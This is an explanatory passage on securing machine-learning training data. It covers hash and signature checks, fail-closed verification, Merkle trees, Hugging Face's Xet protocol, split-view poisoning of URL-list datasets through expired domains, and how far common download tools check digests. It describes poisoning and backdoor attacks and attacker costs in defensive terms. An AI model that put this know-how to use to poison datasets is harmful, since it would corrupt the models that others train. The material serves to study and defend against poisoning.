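The National Security Agency's (NSA) *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations and is not legally binding.

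The agencies tell curators to attach a cryptographic hash to all the raw data a dataset refers to, and users to check the hash at download and discard any data that fails. They want publishers to sign original datasets, and anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. They recommend quantum-resistant signature methods. This advice looks more urgent since OpenAI and Anthropic announced their cryptographic findings in December 2026.

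For data already in use, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only database. They advise organisations to verify the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, to abort the training and audit the data. They also recommend signing a dataset when it first arrives. If the publisher supplied no signature, this amounts to trust on first use, and the organisation may be signing a poisoned copy.

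The agencies' advice on hashes omits an important step, which is to get the expected hash from somewhere the attacker can't change. The student who downloaded SHA256SUMS over plain HTTP, where an attacker could change it, still followed the advice by checking the hash at download. The document also recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" together against tampering, although an attacker can easily forge a simple checksum.

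No direct replacement seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest successor is a guide to AI supply chains, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) describes as a March 2026 revision of an earlier Australian publication. Agencies from eight countries back it, including the NSA but not CISA. The revision adds advice to keep outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it to internal ones. The full guide, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, also warns that hashes and signatures show only that data matches its source and don't reveal changes made before publication.

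In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what an inventory of an AI system's components should contain. The inventory's author should sign it and include each model's hash and the name of the hash algorithm. *AIBOM Fields Explained*, by the software company Redwerk, lists a dataset's hash and provenance among the entries for data. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops.

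The inventory's author may not be the organisation that made the component. If the student's university wrote an inventory for the classifier and hashed the altered images-2.tar, the entry would have a valid signature but the wrong digest. Anyone verifying the dataset would still need the institute's own digest.

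## How strict verification is carried out

Even with the right digests, a client can end up training on an altered file. A script might check the archives but not the labels, extract an archive before hashing it, or print a warning and carry on. Strict verification avoids these mistakes by following a fixed order:

1. Get the manifest for the chosen version from a source the attacker doesn't control, and check its signature if it has one.
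2. Download the files to a quarantine folder, which no training program reads.
3. When the downloads finish, remove everyone else's permission to write to that folder.
4. Compare the file names with the manifest, and stop if any file is missing or extra.
5. Compute the SHA-256 digest of every file exactly as it arrived.
6. Have a program compare the full digests, and stop if any of them differ.
7. Extract the archives and load the data.

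If a step fails, or the client can't complete it, the files stay in quarantine. Engineers call this failing closed.

### What the steps prevent

The client reads the manifest first so that it knows what it should receive before the attacker sends anything. Choosing the version in advance also prevents the attacker from rolling the client back to a withdrawn version.

A quarantine folder prevents a colleague's scheduled training run from picking up images-2.tar while the student's script is still hashing it. It also delays extraction until the hash has been checked, because a malicious archive can write files elsewhere on the disk when it is extracted.

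Comparing file names against the list catches changes that checking digests alone would miss. A script that opens every archive in the folder would load an unlisted images-4.tar, even if all four listed files were genuine. If an attacker blocks labels.csv, a script that doesn't check for missing files may train on outdated labels from an older copy on the disk.

A program should compare the digests because people who do it by eye often look only at the first and last few characters. Four characters at each end amount to 32 bits, which an attacker can match after about four billion attempts. Each attempt takes little computation because the attacker varies only some filler at the end of the poisoned archive, so SHA-256 has to reprocess just the last block or two. An ordinary computer could finish in well under an hour, whereas matching all 64 characters is infeasible.

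### Changes between the check and the use

A digest describes the bytes that the program read while hashing. If a colleague's script or an intruder replaces the archive between hashing and extraction, the client extracts an unchecked file. Removing write permission before hashing prevents most such replacements, although an intruder with administrator rights can still change the file.

For a small file like labels.csv, the client can close the gap more fully by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading the same bytes. This doesn't work for an archive larger than the computer's memory. Extracting the archive while hashing it would save time, but the extraction program would then handle unverified data.

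The same gap can appear by accident when a script downloads a file, checks it, and then passes the web address to a library that downloads the file again. The check succeeds, but the model trains on the second copy, which the script never checked.

When archives are cached, years can pass between verifying them and using them. In the running example, the group should therefore hash the stored archives again before any important training run.

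The archives' digests don't cover the extracted files, so the group should make its own manifest of all 90,000 photographs immediately after extracting them from verified archives. It can then check the photographs directly in later runs.

### One altered file out of four

Suppose the student now follows the seven steps and the attacker on the department's router again replaces images-2.tar. The institute's manifest arrives intact over HTTPS. The digests below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

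| File | Expected digest | Computed digest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| images-1.tar | 4e1f09c7… | 4e1f09c7… | Match |
| images-2.tar | 91bc62d0… | e7035a18… | Mismatch |
| images-3.tar | 0ad87f3e… | 0ad87f3e… | Match |
| labels.csv | c25b9e44… | c25b9e44… | Match |

The strict client stops with an error and releases none of the four files. Three of them are genuine, but training on those alone would let the attacker choose which third of the photographs to exclude.

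The student can download images-2.tar again, preferably over another network. If the new copy matches, it is safe to use, however many attempts it took. The student should keep the bad copy, because it may be the only evidence of the attack.

A client that warns about a hash mismatch and continues does the same computation as a strict client, but then trains on the altered photographs. If the script runs overnight, the warning is easy to miss among thousands of log lines, and by morning the group has a model with respectable accuracy.

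Another kind of client stops at a mismatch but accepts any file that has no listed digest. It would have caught the altered archive. The table compares how this client and the others handle a missing digest.

| Event | Strict client | Client that warns and continues | Client that accepts unlisted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| images-2.tar altered | Stops | Trains after a warning | Stops |
| labels.csv altered, with no digest listed | Stops | Trains after a warning | Trains without a warning |
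| Extra archive added | Stops | Trains after a warning | Trains without a warning |
| Manifest blocked | Stops | Trains after a warning | Trains without a warning |

The blocked manifest is the most worrying case. An attacker on the route can easily stop the manifest from arriving, even over HTTPS. If the client continues without it, the attacker can disable every check without breaking any cryptography.

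Failing closed lets an attacker delay the group by repeatedly sending bad files. It also stops every strict client from working if the institute corrects a typing error in labels.csv but forgets to update the manifest. A script should therefore report which file failed and both digests, so that the student can ask the institute about it and has less reason to turn the check off.

### Checking parts of a large dataset

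A client can't check a file against a single digest until the last byte has arrived. That is inconvenient for a dataset of several terabytes, especially if the user needs only part of it or wants to start training during the download.

Splitting the dataset into many files lets a client download and check only the ones it needs, such as 20 of the 1,000 files listed in a manifest. If the client uses all 1,000 files but checks only a random 100, it has a 90% chance of missing a single altered file, and one altered file may be enough for an attack to succeed.

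Training during the download requires smaller pieces. One terabyte contains about 15 million pieces of 64 KiB (65,536 bytes), and their SHA-256 digests would take up about 490 MB. The client would have to get all of them from a trusted source. With a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that Berghoff proposed for training records, the client needs only one 32-byte root from that source.

The street dataset is small enough to show the whole tree. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ be the digests of images-1.tar, images-2.tar, images-3.tar and labels.csv. The institute computes

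*p* = *H*(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂)

*q* = *H*(ℓ₃ ‖ ℓ₄)

*r* = *H*(*p* ‖ *q*)

where ‖ means writing one value directly after the other. It then publishes the root *r* on its own website.

A colleague who needs only images-2.tar downloads it from the mirror, along with ℓ₁ and *q*. The colleague hashes the archive to get ℓ₂, hashes ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂ to get *p*, and hashes *p* ‖ *q*. If the result equals *r*, the archive is genuine. An altered archive changes ℓ₂, which changes *p* and then the final result.

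The two extra hashes, ℓ₁ and *q*, are called the proof and can come from an untrusted mirror. An attacker can replace them too, but would have to find values that still lead to *r*, which is infeasible for the same reason that finding a second preimage is.

The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree below the root. Each level has half as many hashes as the one beneath it, so a proof for a dataset of *N* pieces contains about log₂ *N* hashes, and doubling the dataset adds one more.

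| Number of pieces | Hashes in the proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| About 15 million (1 TB in 64 KiB pieces) | 24 | 768 bytes |

Each proof verifies one piece in one position. A client that wants the complete dataset must also know how many pieces there are and check every position, or an attacker could leave pieces out.

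### Root hashes for training data

Dahme, who made a classifier mistake trucks for cars by changing 48 labels, proposes a Merkle tree as a defence. Each leaf of the tree covers one recording:

ℓᵢ = SHA-256(idᵢ ‖ *y*ᵢ ‖ *w*ᵢ ‖ *s*ᵢ)

Here idᵢ identifies the recording and *y*ᵢ is its label. The other two values are digests of the sound file and of its spectrogram, the picture of frequencies over time that the network learns from. The developer signs the root. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and aborts if it has changed.

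The leaf must include the label, so that changing even one label from truck to car changes the root. Hashes of the spectrogram files alone would still match after the relabelling attack, which left the spectrograms unchanged, though Dahme lists these hashes as a control that detects relabelling.

If a program applies the formula by simply joining the identifier and the label, recording 1 with label 23 gives the same text as recording 12 with label 3. Fixed lengths or separators prevent this. Dahme builds the tree only after generating the spectrograms, so the tree would commit to any changes made before then. The proposal therefore has every earlier stage sign its output as well.

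OpenFL, a framework for training a model across several organisations without pooling their data, can also verify datasets. In OpenFL's *Verifiable Datasets and Data Sources*, a dataset can combine files from a local disk, Amazon storage and Microsoft Azure storage under one root hash. One function verifies the whole dataset against that hash, and another verifies a single file against a digest that the caller supplies.

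OpenFL can also check items as the training program loads them, which leaves less time for someone to replace a file after the check. The documentation doesn't define how the software computes the root hash, which may not be a Merkle root. The client can save the dataset's description, including the root hash, as a text file. Anyone who can change both that file and the data can defeat the check, so the client still needs a trusted copy of the root hash.

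### Content addressing in Xet

Hugging Face's Xet protocol identifies data by its hash, a method called content addressing. Unlike a web address, where the owner can change the data, a hash matches only one version of the data. This protects a client only if the client hashes the data it receives.

Xet divides a file into chunks of 8 to 128 KiB. It runs a small calculation over the bytes and ends a chunk where 16 bits of the result are all zero, which happens about once every 64 KiB. If the institute added a photograph at the start of an archive, fixed-size pieces would all shift and change, but most of Xet's chunks would stay the same because the cuts depend on the content. The hub wouldn't have to store those chunks again.

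A xorb is a container for a group of chunks. According to Hugging Face's *Xorb Formation & Serialization Format*, a xorb can be up to 64 MiB and typically contains about 1,024 chunks. A 10 GB archive would have roughly 150,000 chunks in 150 xorbs, with fewer new xorbs if the hub already had some of the data.

The engineer Frank Denis published the latest draft specification of the Hugging Face protocol in June 2026. Under its rules, the software hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, a faster alternative to SHA-256 with the same output length. It then combines the chunk hashes and sizes in a Merkle tree, joining up to nine hashes at a time, and hashes the root once more to get the file hash.

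BLAKE3 can take a key as an extra input. Xet uses different keys for chunks, for the joins in the tree and for the final step, so that an attacker can't pass off a join as a chunk. The keys are public, so anyone can compute the hashes.

A Xet file hash won't match the output of an ordinary BLAKE3 program, which doesn't use these keys or divide the file in the same way. Xet also reverses each group of eight bytes when it writes a hash as text. For a chunk containing "Hello World!", the hash begins with the bytes a29cfb08e608d4d8, but the text begins with d8d408e608fb9ca2. A script that doesn't account for this will report a mismatch for a genuine file.

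To download a file, the client sends the file hash to the hub. The hub returns an ordered list of terms, each specifying a xorb and a range of chunks within it.

Once the client has fetched and decompressed the chunks, it can hash them, rebuild the tree and compare the result with the file hash it requested. This would expose a change made by the delivery network, but not one made at the hub, because the hub also supplies the file hash. *Getting a File ID from the Hugging Face Hub* explains that the request can name either a branch, such as "main", or an exact commit. The client should name a commit, because a branch can move to a new version, and the new file will match its own new hash.

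### What a Xet client must verify

A client can follow the Xet specifications without checking any hashes. Hugging Face's download instructions require a length check but include no step for comparing hashes. Hugging Face's *File Reconstruction* says only that a client can validate a file by hashing the result.

Denis's draft for the Hugging Face protocol goes slightly further, saying clients "SHOULD verify hashes when possible", particularly for downloads. In internet specifications, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and "must" marks a requirement. The draft uses "must" for some format checks, such as rejecting a chunk with an impossible size, but an attacker can easily satisfy those. It is also an individual's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

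Partial downloads are harder to verify. The hub's reply gives the hash of each xorb but not of its chunks. A client that fetches 40 chunks out of 1,024 can't compute the xorb's hash, and the reply doesn't include a Merkle proof to replace the missing chunks. In practice the client has to wait for the whole file and check the file hash, so it can't use Xet's tree to verify the file piece by piece, as a hash tree would normally allow.

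It is unclear whether Hugging Face's standard client checks the file hash by default. The client's source code includes *xet-data 1.5.2*, which has a function that splits a local file into chunks again and recomputes its Xet hash. The comments list verifying downloads as one use, but the function is separate and another program has to call it.

In *xet-client 1.5.2*, the call that fetches a term's data accepts an expected length but no expected hash. This suggests the client relies on lengths during the transfer, though another part of it could still compare hashes afterwards. The package page for *hf-xet* now lists version 1.8.0, which may behave differently.

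The hub records a SHA-256 digest for each large file, and a user can compare it with the digest of the finished download. The third-party client *hf-fetch-model 0.9.3* has a function that does this and returns an error if the digests differ.

Caching makes an early check more valuable. The draft states that data cached under a given hash never goes out of date, which is true of genuine data. But if a client caches an altered chunk without checking it, the chunk can end up in every later file that shares it, including corrected versions of the dataset.

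### How long hashing takes

Hashing is usually much faster than downloading. A reasonable assumption for SHA-256 is 500 MB per second on one core of a recent computer. Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256 and can manage around 1.5 GB per second. The table applies these round figures to one terabyte (a trillion bytes).

| Task | Assumed speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Download over a 100 Mbit/s connection | 12.5 MB/s | 22 hours |
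| Download over a 1 Gbit/s connection | 125 MB/s | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Download over a 10 Gbit/s connection | 1.25 GB/s | 13 minutes |
| Read from a hard disk | 200 MB/s | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| SHA-256 on one core | 500 MB/s | 33 minutes |
| SHA-256 with special instructions | 1.5 GB/s | 11 minutes |

On a 1 Gbit/s connection, even the slower hashing speed adds about a quarter to the download time. A client can avoid most of that wait by hashing the data as it arrives. However, this checks the bytes as they come from the network, so it would miss an error that occurs when the computer writes them to disk. On a 10 Gbit/s connection, a single core hashing at 500 MB per second can't keep up, but several cores can hash different files at once.

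If the dataset is on a hard disk, reading it takes longer than hashing it, so a faster hash function wouldn't help much. A group can estimate the time for a terabyte by timing the hash of a 10 GB file and multiplying by 100. Checking a cached copy again takes the same amount of time, which for a terabyte on a hard disk is under an hour and a half before a training run that may last for days.

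## Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Suppose the institute in the running example could not afford to host its photographs, so it published only a list of 90,000 web addresses with a class beside each. The student would have to fetch the pictures from thousands of websites, and the owner of any of those sites could change a picture at any time. The student could still check the list against a signed digest, but that check would cover only the addresses and classes.

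### Split-view poisoning

The publisher of such a list views the picture at each address and records a label or caption for it. A client downloads from the same address months or years later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker gains control of the address between the two visits and serves a different picture. Carlini and colleagues, who named the attack, assume that the attacker can't edit the list, so the original label or caption is now paired with the attacker's picture.

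In split-view poisoning, unlike interception, the client reaches the right server, but the content there has changed. If the attacker bought the domain, the attacker also controls the server. The attacker doesn't need to be on the client's route or know when the client will download. In both attacks, the client receives bytes that the publisher never saw.

The same list can be open to both domain takeover and tampering in transit. Slides for a talk by Carlini and colleagues show 31 addresses from an image list, 15 of which use plain HTTP. Someone on the network path between the client and the server could replace those 15 images without owning any of the domains.

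An attacker could also hack a website or pressure its owner, but most changes have innocent causes. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner of an image can replace or remove it, so a later download may differ from what the dataset's publisher collected.

### Expired domains in ten datasets

People rent domain names, and if the holder of a name stops paying, anyone can take it over. Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten image datasets an attacker could control by taking over lapsed domains.

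They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted it as expired if all four lookups found that the name didn't exist. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a company that sells domain names was offering it that August, and excluded names that speculators had already bought to resell. The table shows seven of the ten datasets, and its last two columns give minimum values.

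| Dataset | Published | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
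| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |

Older lists were generally easier to poison, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, 30 August 2022. An attacker could have spent under $1,000 on expired domains and controlled 0.1% of its images. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected early had expired before its release.

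At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, while the OpenCLIP poisoning experiment needed only 1,000. However, images on the cheapest domains don't necessarily have captions that suit an attack. For the experiment, Carlini and colleagues picked images with suitable captions from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total.

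These figures are for 2022 and 2023. More domains will have expired since then, and others will have new owners, so an attacker's costs in 2026 could be quite different.

### Measuring downloads without poisoning them

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, and by 2022 many laboratories already had copies of the older datasets. To find out whether anyone was still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset. Three were the available domains with the most images, and three were chosen at random. For a year from August 2022, their server logged every request and replied that the file didn't exist. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

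The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. Requests from one internet address counted as a download only if they covered at least 90% of the dataset's images on the six purchased domains, including some from each domain, and at least half of the address's requests to those domains were for images in the dataset.

The clients also requested images in the same order as the list. Because the lists are in random order, this would be very unlikely unless the clients were downloading from the list. Some finished the list in a few hours, while others took weeks.

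In six months of data, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number was probably higher, because their test could miss downloads that a client split among several internet addresses.

To check whether anyone had already carried out the attack, they also searched for domains where both the images and the owner had changed. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original images, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. For LAION-400M they had only embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to summarise each image. Judging by these, 183 million of the 408 million images had changed by August 2022. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious, but that was a small sample of the 4.2 million domains with at least one changed image.

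### A digest for every image

The publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by hashing each picture on first download and adding the digest *h*ᵢ = *H*(*x*ᵢ) to the list. The client then discards any picture whose digest doesn't match *h*ᵢ. This works against a new domain owner, a hacked website and a man-in-the-middle attacker, as long as the client got the list from a trusted source.

The digest must be computed from the image's bytes. LAION once released a version of LAION-5B with hashes computed from each address and caption. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a bus with one of a stop sign, the address and caption stay the same, so the hash still matches.

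Storage is not a serious obstacle. SHA-256 digests for 5.5 billion images would need about 177 GB, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images.

Timing matters more, because a digest can reveal only changes made after the publisher computes it. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022, but LAION (2024) dates its image hashes to early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had raised the problem. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the group discarded the photographs once it had computed their embeddings. It presumably had to download them again to hash them, so the digest of any picture replaced in the meantime would match the replacement.

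LAION also describes these hashes as MD5 and SHA-1, although Carlini and colleagues report that it released SHA-256 digests. MD5 protects against someone who buys a domain after the hashing, but not against the website's original owner, who could use a collision as the malicious volunteer does in the running example. The owner would have to expect the publisher's visit, but *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) notes that such lists draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that anyone can study.

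The client must hash each picture before changing it. Many download scripts shrink pictures as they arrive, and the one for CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images, also blurs marked faces. The stored files will then no longer match the publisher's digests, so the client needs to make its own manifest of them for later checks, as with the photographs extracted from an archive.

### Which lists had digests by 2026

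Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem and suggested adding SHA-256 digests. The maintainers of six datasets added them. The table shows the status of each dataset afterwards, based on public documents.

| Dataset | Digest of each image's content |
|---|---|
| PubFig and FaceScrub | Yes, already before the study |
| Conceptual 12M | Yes, in a separate file |
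| Conceptual Captions | Yes, according to Carlini and colleagues |
| LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B | Yes, according to Carlini and colleagues |
| COYO-700M | Only a perceptual hash |
| MMC4-FF, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb (all 2023) | No |
| CommonPool (2023) | Yes, in the list itself |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Unclear |

The three lists without digests came out after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings. CommonPool does include a SHA-256 field for each image, which its publishers' paper, *DataComp* (2023), describes as a safeguard against data poisoning.

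Clients can easily miss digests that aren't in the list of addresses. Google's *Conceptual 12M* (2021) offers a 2.12 GB file with a SHA-256 and an MD5 digest for each address, separate from the 2.5 GB list of addresses and captions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Conceptual 12M* describes a copy with only the addresses and captions. A client who downloads that copy has no digests to check the images against and may not learn that any exist. Google's *Conceptual Captions* lists columns for the caption and the address but doesn't mention digests. A client would have to learn about them elsewhere, for example from Carlini and colleagues, who keep a backup of the digests for some datasets.

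LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned list of 5.5 billion pairs, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION identified 2,236 links to remove by comparing image hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, so nobody had to open the images.

LAION says the hashes keep unknown pictures out of training sets built from the new list, because a client can reject pictures that don't match. This works only if the client has the hashes and compares them. LAION's announcement doesn't list the columns in the released files. In May 2026, LAION's Hugging Face page for the largest English part still had no description of the dataset, and users had to share their contact details to open the files. That part had been downloaded 1,781 times in the preceding month. Anyone planning to use Re-LAION-5B should check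 whether the files include image hashes before downloading any pictures.

Researchers still publish and use lists without digests. *Theia* (2026) uses Incidents1M, a set of disaster photographs that its publishers distribute as addresses and labels. The downloader in *Theia* saves each picture under a temporary name and renames it only when the transfer is complete, to avoid keeping partial files and error pages saved as images. If an address fails permanently, the program tries another from the remaining 1.7 million, until it has exactly 100,000 pictures. These precautions deal with broken links, but the program would still accept an intact picture served by a domain's new owner.

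### How much data strict checking discards

Strict checking of a URL list can discard a lot of genuine data. Carlini and colleagues compared an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions with what the same addresses returned in 2023.

| Conceptual Captions images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 dataset | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
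| Online with a matching digest | 1.1 million | 33% |

A client that rejected every image whose hash didn't match would have kept only 38% of the images that were still online. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the remaining matches disappeared each year.

Most of the 1.8 million mismatches were probably harmless. A website may recompress its photographs, convert them to a newer format, crop them or shrink them for phones. It may also remove the camera metadata, which leaves every pixel the same. Each of these changes alters the file's bytes and therefore its digest, so the client can't use the digest to tell a recompressed image from a poisoned one.

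For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.08% of the images in Conceptual Captions, or roughly 2,600. To exclude that many poisoned images, the strict client discards nearly 700 times as many changed images. But a few thousand poisoned images can be enough for a successful attack, and the client can't distinguish them from other changed images.

The losses may also distort the dataset. Lee and colleagues found that the 50 largest sources supplied about 45% of the accessible images in an English sample of CommonPool. If one of those sources recompresses its whole collection, all of its images will fail the check, and the client could lose most of its examples of the kinds of images people post there.

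A client with a very large list can tolerate this more easily. In 2025, Lee and colleagues could still download about 77% of the CommonPool images they tried. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a similar rate of 76.1% for 372 million addresses from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool. Only 39.6% of the addresses gave usable images, mainly because many pictures had a side shorter than 256 pixels. Neither download rate measures how many images still match their digests. If CommonPool images matched at the same rate as those in Conceptual Captions, a strict client would still have about 3.7 billion images before removing any for quality.

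Researchers who already discard half of their downloads for being too small can probably accept a loss of this kind. The loss is much more serious for a list of three million images, and a fixed copy would be better if the client can get one legally.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks rather than its bytes. A typical one shrinks the picture to a tiny greyscale version, measures its broad pattern of light and dark, and records the result in 64 bits. Recompressing or resizing the picture changes few or none of those bits. The client counts the bits that differ between the expected and computed hashes, and accepts the picture if the count is below a chosen limit.

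COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which would let a client keep many of the pictures that strict checking discards. But an attacker can exploit this tolerance by changing a poisoned picture slightly, checking whether its hash has moved closer to the target, and repeating until it is close enough, which does not work against SHA-256. Carlini and colleagues therefore conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack.

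Some poisoned pictures might pass without any such effort. The backdoor in the MNIST experiment used one bright pixel, and *Trainwreck* made changes that people would hardly notice. A hash that tolerates small differences may well fail to detect either.

Perceptual hashes are still useful for finding accidental problems. They would detect the speculator's advertisements and many error pages, and they can help sort the files that fail a SHA-256 check. If a picture has changed only slightly and its domain has the same owner as before, the most likely explanation is recompression. If the domain has a new owner, the client should reject the picture however similar it looks. Ownership records won't reveal a hacked website, though, so a client that accepts slightly changed pictures because the owner is the same is no longer doing strict verification.

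### Central copies

If the publisher stores the pictures itself, the dataset becomes an ordinary set of archives, and strict checking no longer discards any data. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence but consider it unrealistic for most web-scale datasets because of cost, privacy and copyright.

Publishing a dataset as a list of web addresses shifts the cost of delivering the images from the publisher to the websites that host them. At an assumed price of 5 cents per gigabyte, delivering 300 TB of images to one client would cost $15,000. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) notes that these websites often belong to public institutions, and that rising hosting costs are one reason websites restrict automated downloads.

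Google says it can't legally provide the images in Conceptual 12M because it doesn't own them. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English-language examples in CommonPool carry a copyright notice. They also found that 60% of the examples from the 50 largest sources came from websites whose terms prohibit automated copying. Publishing a list moves the responsibility from the publisher to the client, but the problem remains because every client still has to copy the images.

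Privacy is the best argument against a permanent copy. Hong and colleagues found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool, and estimate that at least 136,000 of its images show résumés. If someone removes a passport scan from a website, anyone who later downloads the images from a URL list won't receive it, whereas a central archive would keep distributing it until the publisher took it out. Digests are a reasonable compromise because they let the owner delete a picture but prevent anyone from replacing it unnoticed.

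Some publishers avoid the legal difficulty by choosing different images. *Public Domain 12M* stores its own copies of pictures that its maintainers believe are in the public domain. If a picture has to be removed, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million others. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) takes a related approach with CommonCatalog, a collection of pictures under Creative Commons licences that permit redistribution. Such collections are far smaller than the web lists. Public Domain 12M, with twelve million images, is about 0.2% of the size of Re-LAION-5B.

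Unofficial central copies also exist, such as *cc3m-wds* on Hugging Face, a copy of Conceptual Captions that somebody downloaded in December 2021. Nobody can poison this copy by buying a domain today, and a client can pin the digests of its archives. But the download took place three years after the list's 2018 release, and the downloader shrank the larger pictures, so those no longer match any digest of the originals. The client has to trust the person who made the copy and every website that supplied a picture that December.

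## Which download tools check digests and why checks are skipped

Most people never compare a digest themselves. They rely on their download tool, and some tools don't check anything. The table compares the common ones. Its last column covers files for which the tool has no expected digest, such as labels.csv if the institute in the running example had listed digests only for the archives.

| Tool | Hash | Source of the expected digest | Checks by default | After a mismatch | No digest available |
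|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Datasets (2026) | SHA-256 | The dataset's metadata on the hub | No | Error | Accepts the file |
| huggingface_hub, ordinary download (2026) | None; compares size | None | No | None | Accepts the file |
| hf cache verify (since version 1.1.0, 2025) | SHA-256, or Git's SHA-1 for small files | The hub | No, a separate command | Error | Warns about files the hub doesn't list |
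| TensorFlow Datasets (4.9.7, 2024) | SHA-256 | A list inside the library | Yes | Error | Accepts the file |
| torchvision (2026) | MD5 | The library's code | Yes | Error | Accepts the file |
| Keras get_file (version 3, 2025) | SHA-256 or MD5 | Whoever calls the function | Only if given a digest | Error | Accepts the file |
| scikit-learn's built-in datasets (2025) | Mostly SHA-256 | Mostly the library's code | Yes | Error | Rarely arises |
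| img2dataset (2025) | MD5, SHA-256 or SHA-512 | A column in the list of addresses | No | Discards the image | Accepts the image |
| A script using wget or curl (2025) | None | None | No | None | Accepts the file |

The rows dated 2024 or 2025 may not match the newest release, so anyone who relies on one of those tools should check the installed version.

Tools that compare digests generally handle a mismatch properly. But several tools don't compare digests by default, and almost all accept a file without a digest.

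### Hugging Face Datasets

Hugging Face Datasets is a Python library that downloads a dataset and prepares it for training. Hugging Face's *Builder classes* lists three verification modes:

- NO_CHECKS turns all checks off.
- BASIC_CHECKS, the default, examines the prepared data, for example whether the training part has the expected number of examples. It ignores the downloaded files.
- ALL_CHECKS also examines the downloaded files, including how many there are and whether their checksums match.

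Hugging Face says the default avoids slowdowns when someone downloads a dataset for the first time, but it gives no measurements. Hashing a 10 GB dataset takes about 20 seconds, which few users would notice. The concern is more reasonable for a terabyte.

An altered images-2.tar would pass BASIC_CHECKS as long as it still contained 30,000 photographs.

The library used to compare checksums by default. In *Error loading dataset*, a user requested Gigaword, a collection of news text, with default settings and got a checksum error. The same request today would skip the comparison.

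Turning on ALL_CHECKS may not help much either. The expected checksums come from metadata in the dataset's own repository, so someone who can change the files there can probably change the metadata too. If the metadata contains no checksums, the library logs that it can't verify them and continues. Missing checksums may be common, because the 2025 version of the library records sizes and numbers of examples on a dataset's page but not checksums.

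By default, the library reuses downloaded files and the prepared dataset if they are already on the disk, so someone who switches to ALL_CHECKS after the first download may check nothing until they force a new one. In streaming mode, the library reads data directly from the remote address without saving a file, so there is no complete file to hash before training begins.

The option use_etag, which is on by default, makes the library "validate the cached files" with the server's ETag. This could mislead a careful user, because comparing ETags detects outdated copies but not fake ones.

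### What huggingface_hub compares

Hugging Face Datasets and many other programs use a separate library, huggingface_hub, to handle the hub's files. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, in an older copy that apparently predates version 1.0, shows that an ordinary HTTP download ended by comparing the file's size with the expected size. Downloads through hf_transfer, an optional faster downloader, got only the same size check.

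Version 1.0 of the huggingface_hub library replaced hf_transfer with hf_xet (Hugging Face, *huggingface_hub v1.0*), but the HTTP path still works the same way. Code that includes a fix listed in Hugging Face's *huggingface-hub 1.18.0* compares only the file size. The library had reached version 1.25.1 by 27 July 2026 (Hugging Face, *huggingface-hub 1.25.1*, 2026).

A download in the 2026 code goes through these steps:

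1. The client asks the hub about the file. The reply includes the size and an ETag, which for a large file is its SHA-256 digest.
2. The client downloads the data to a temporary file.
3. On the HTTP path, it counts the bytes and stops with an error if the number is wrong. On the Xet path, it gives the expected size and Xet hash to hf_xet and makes no comparison of its own afterwards.
4. It moves the file into the cache and names it after the SHA-256 digest from step 1.

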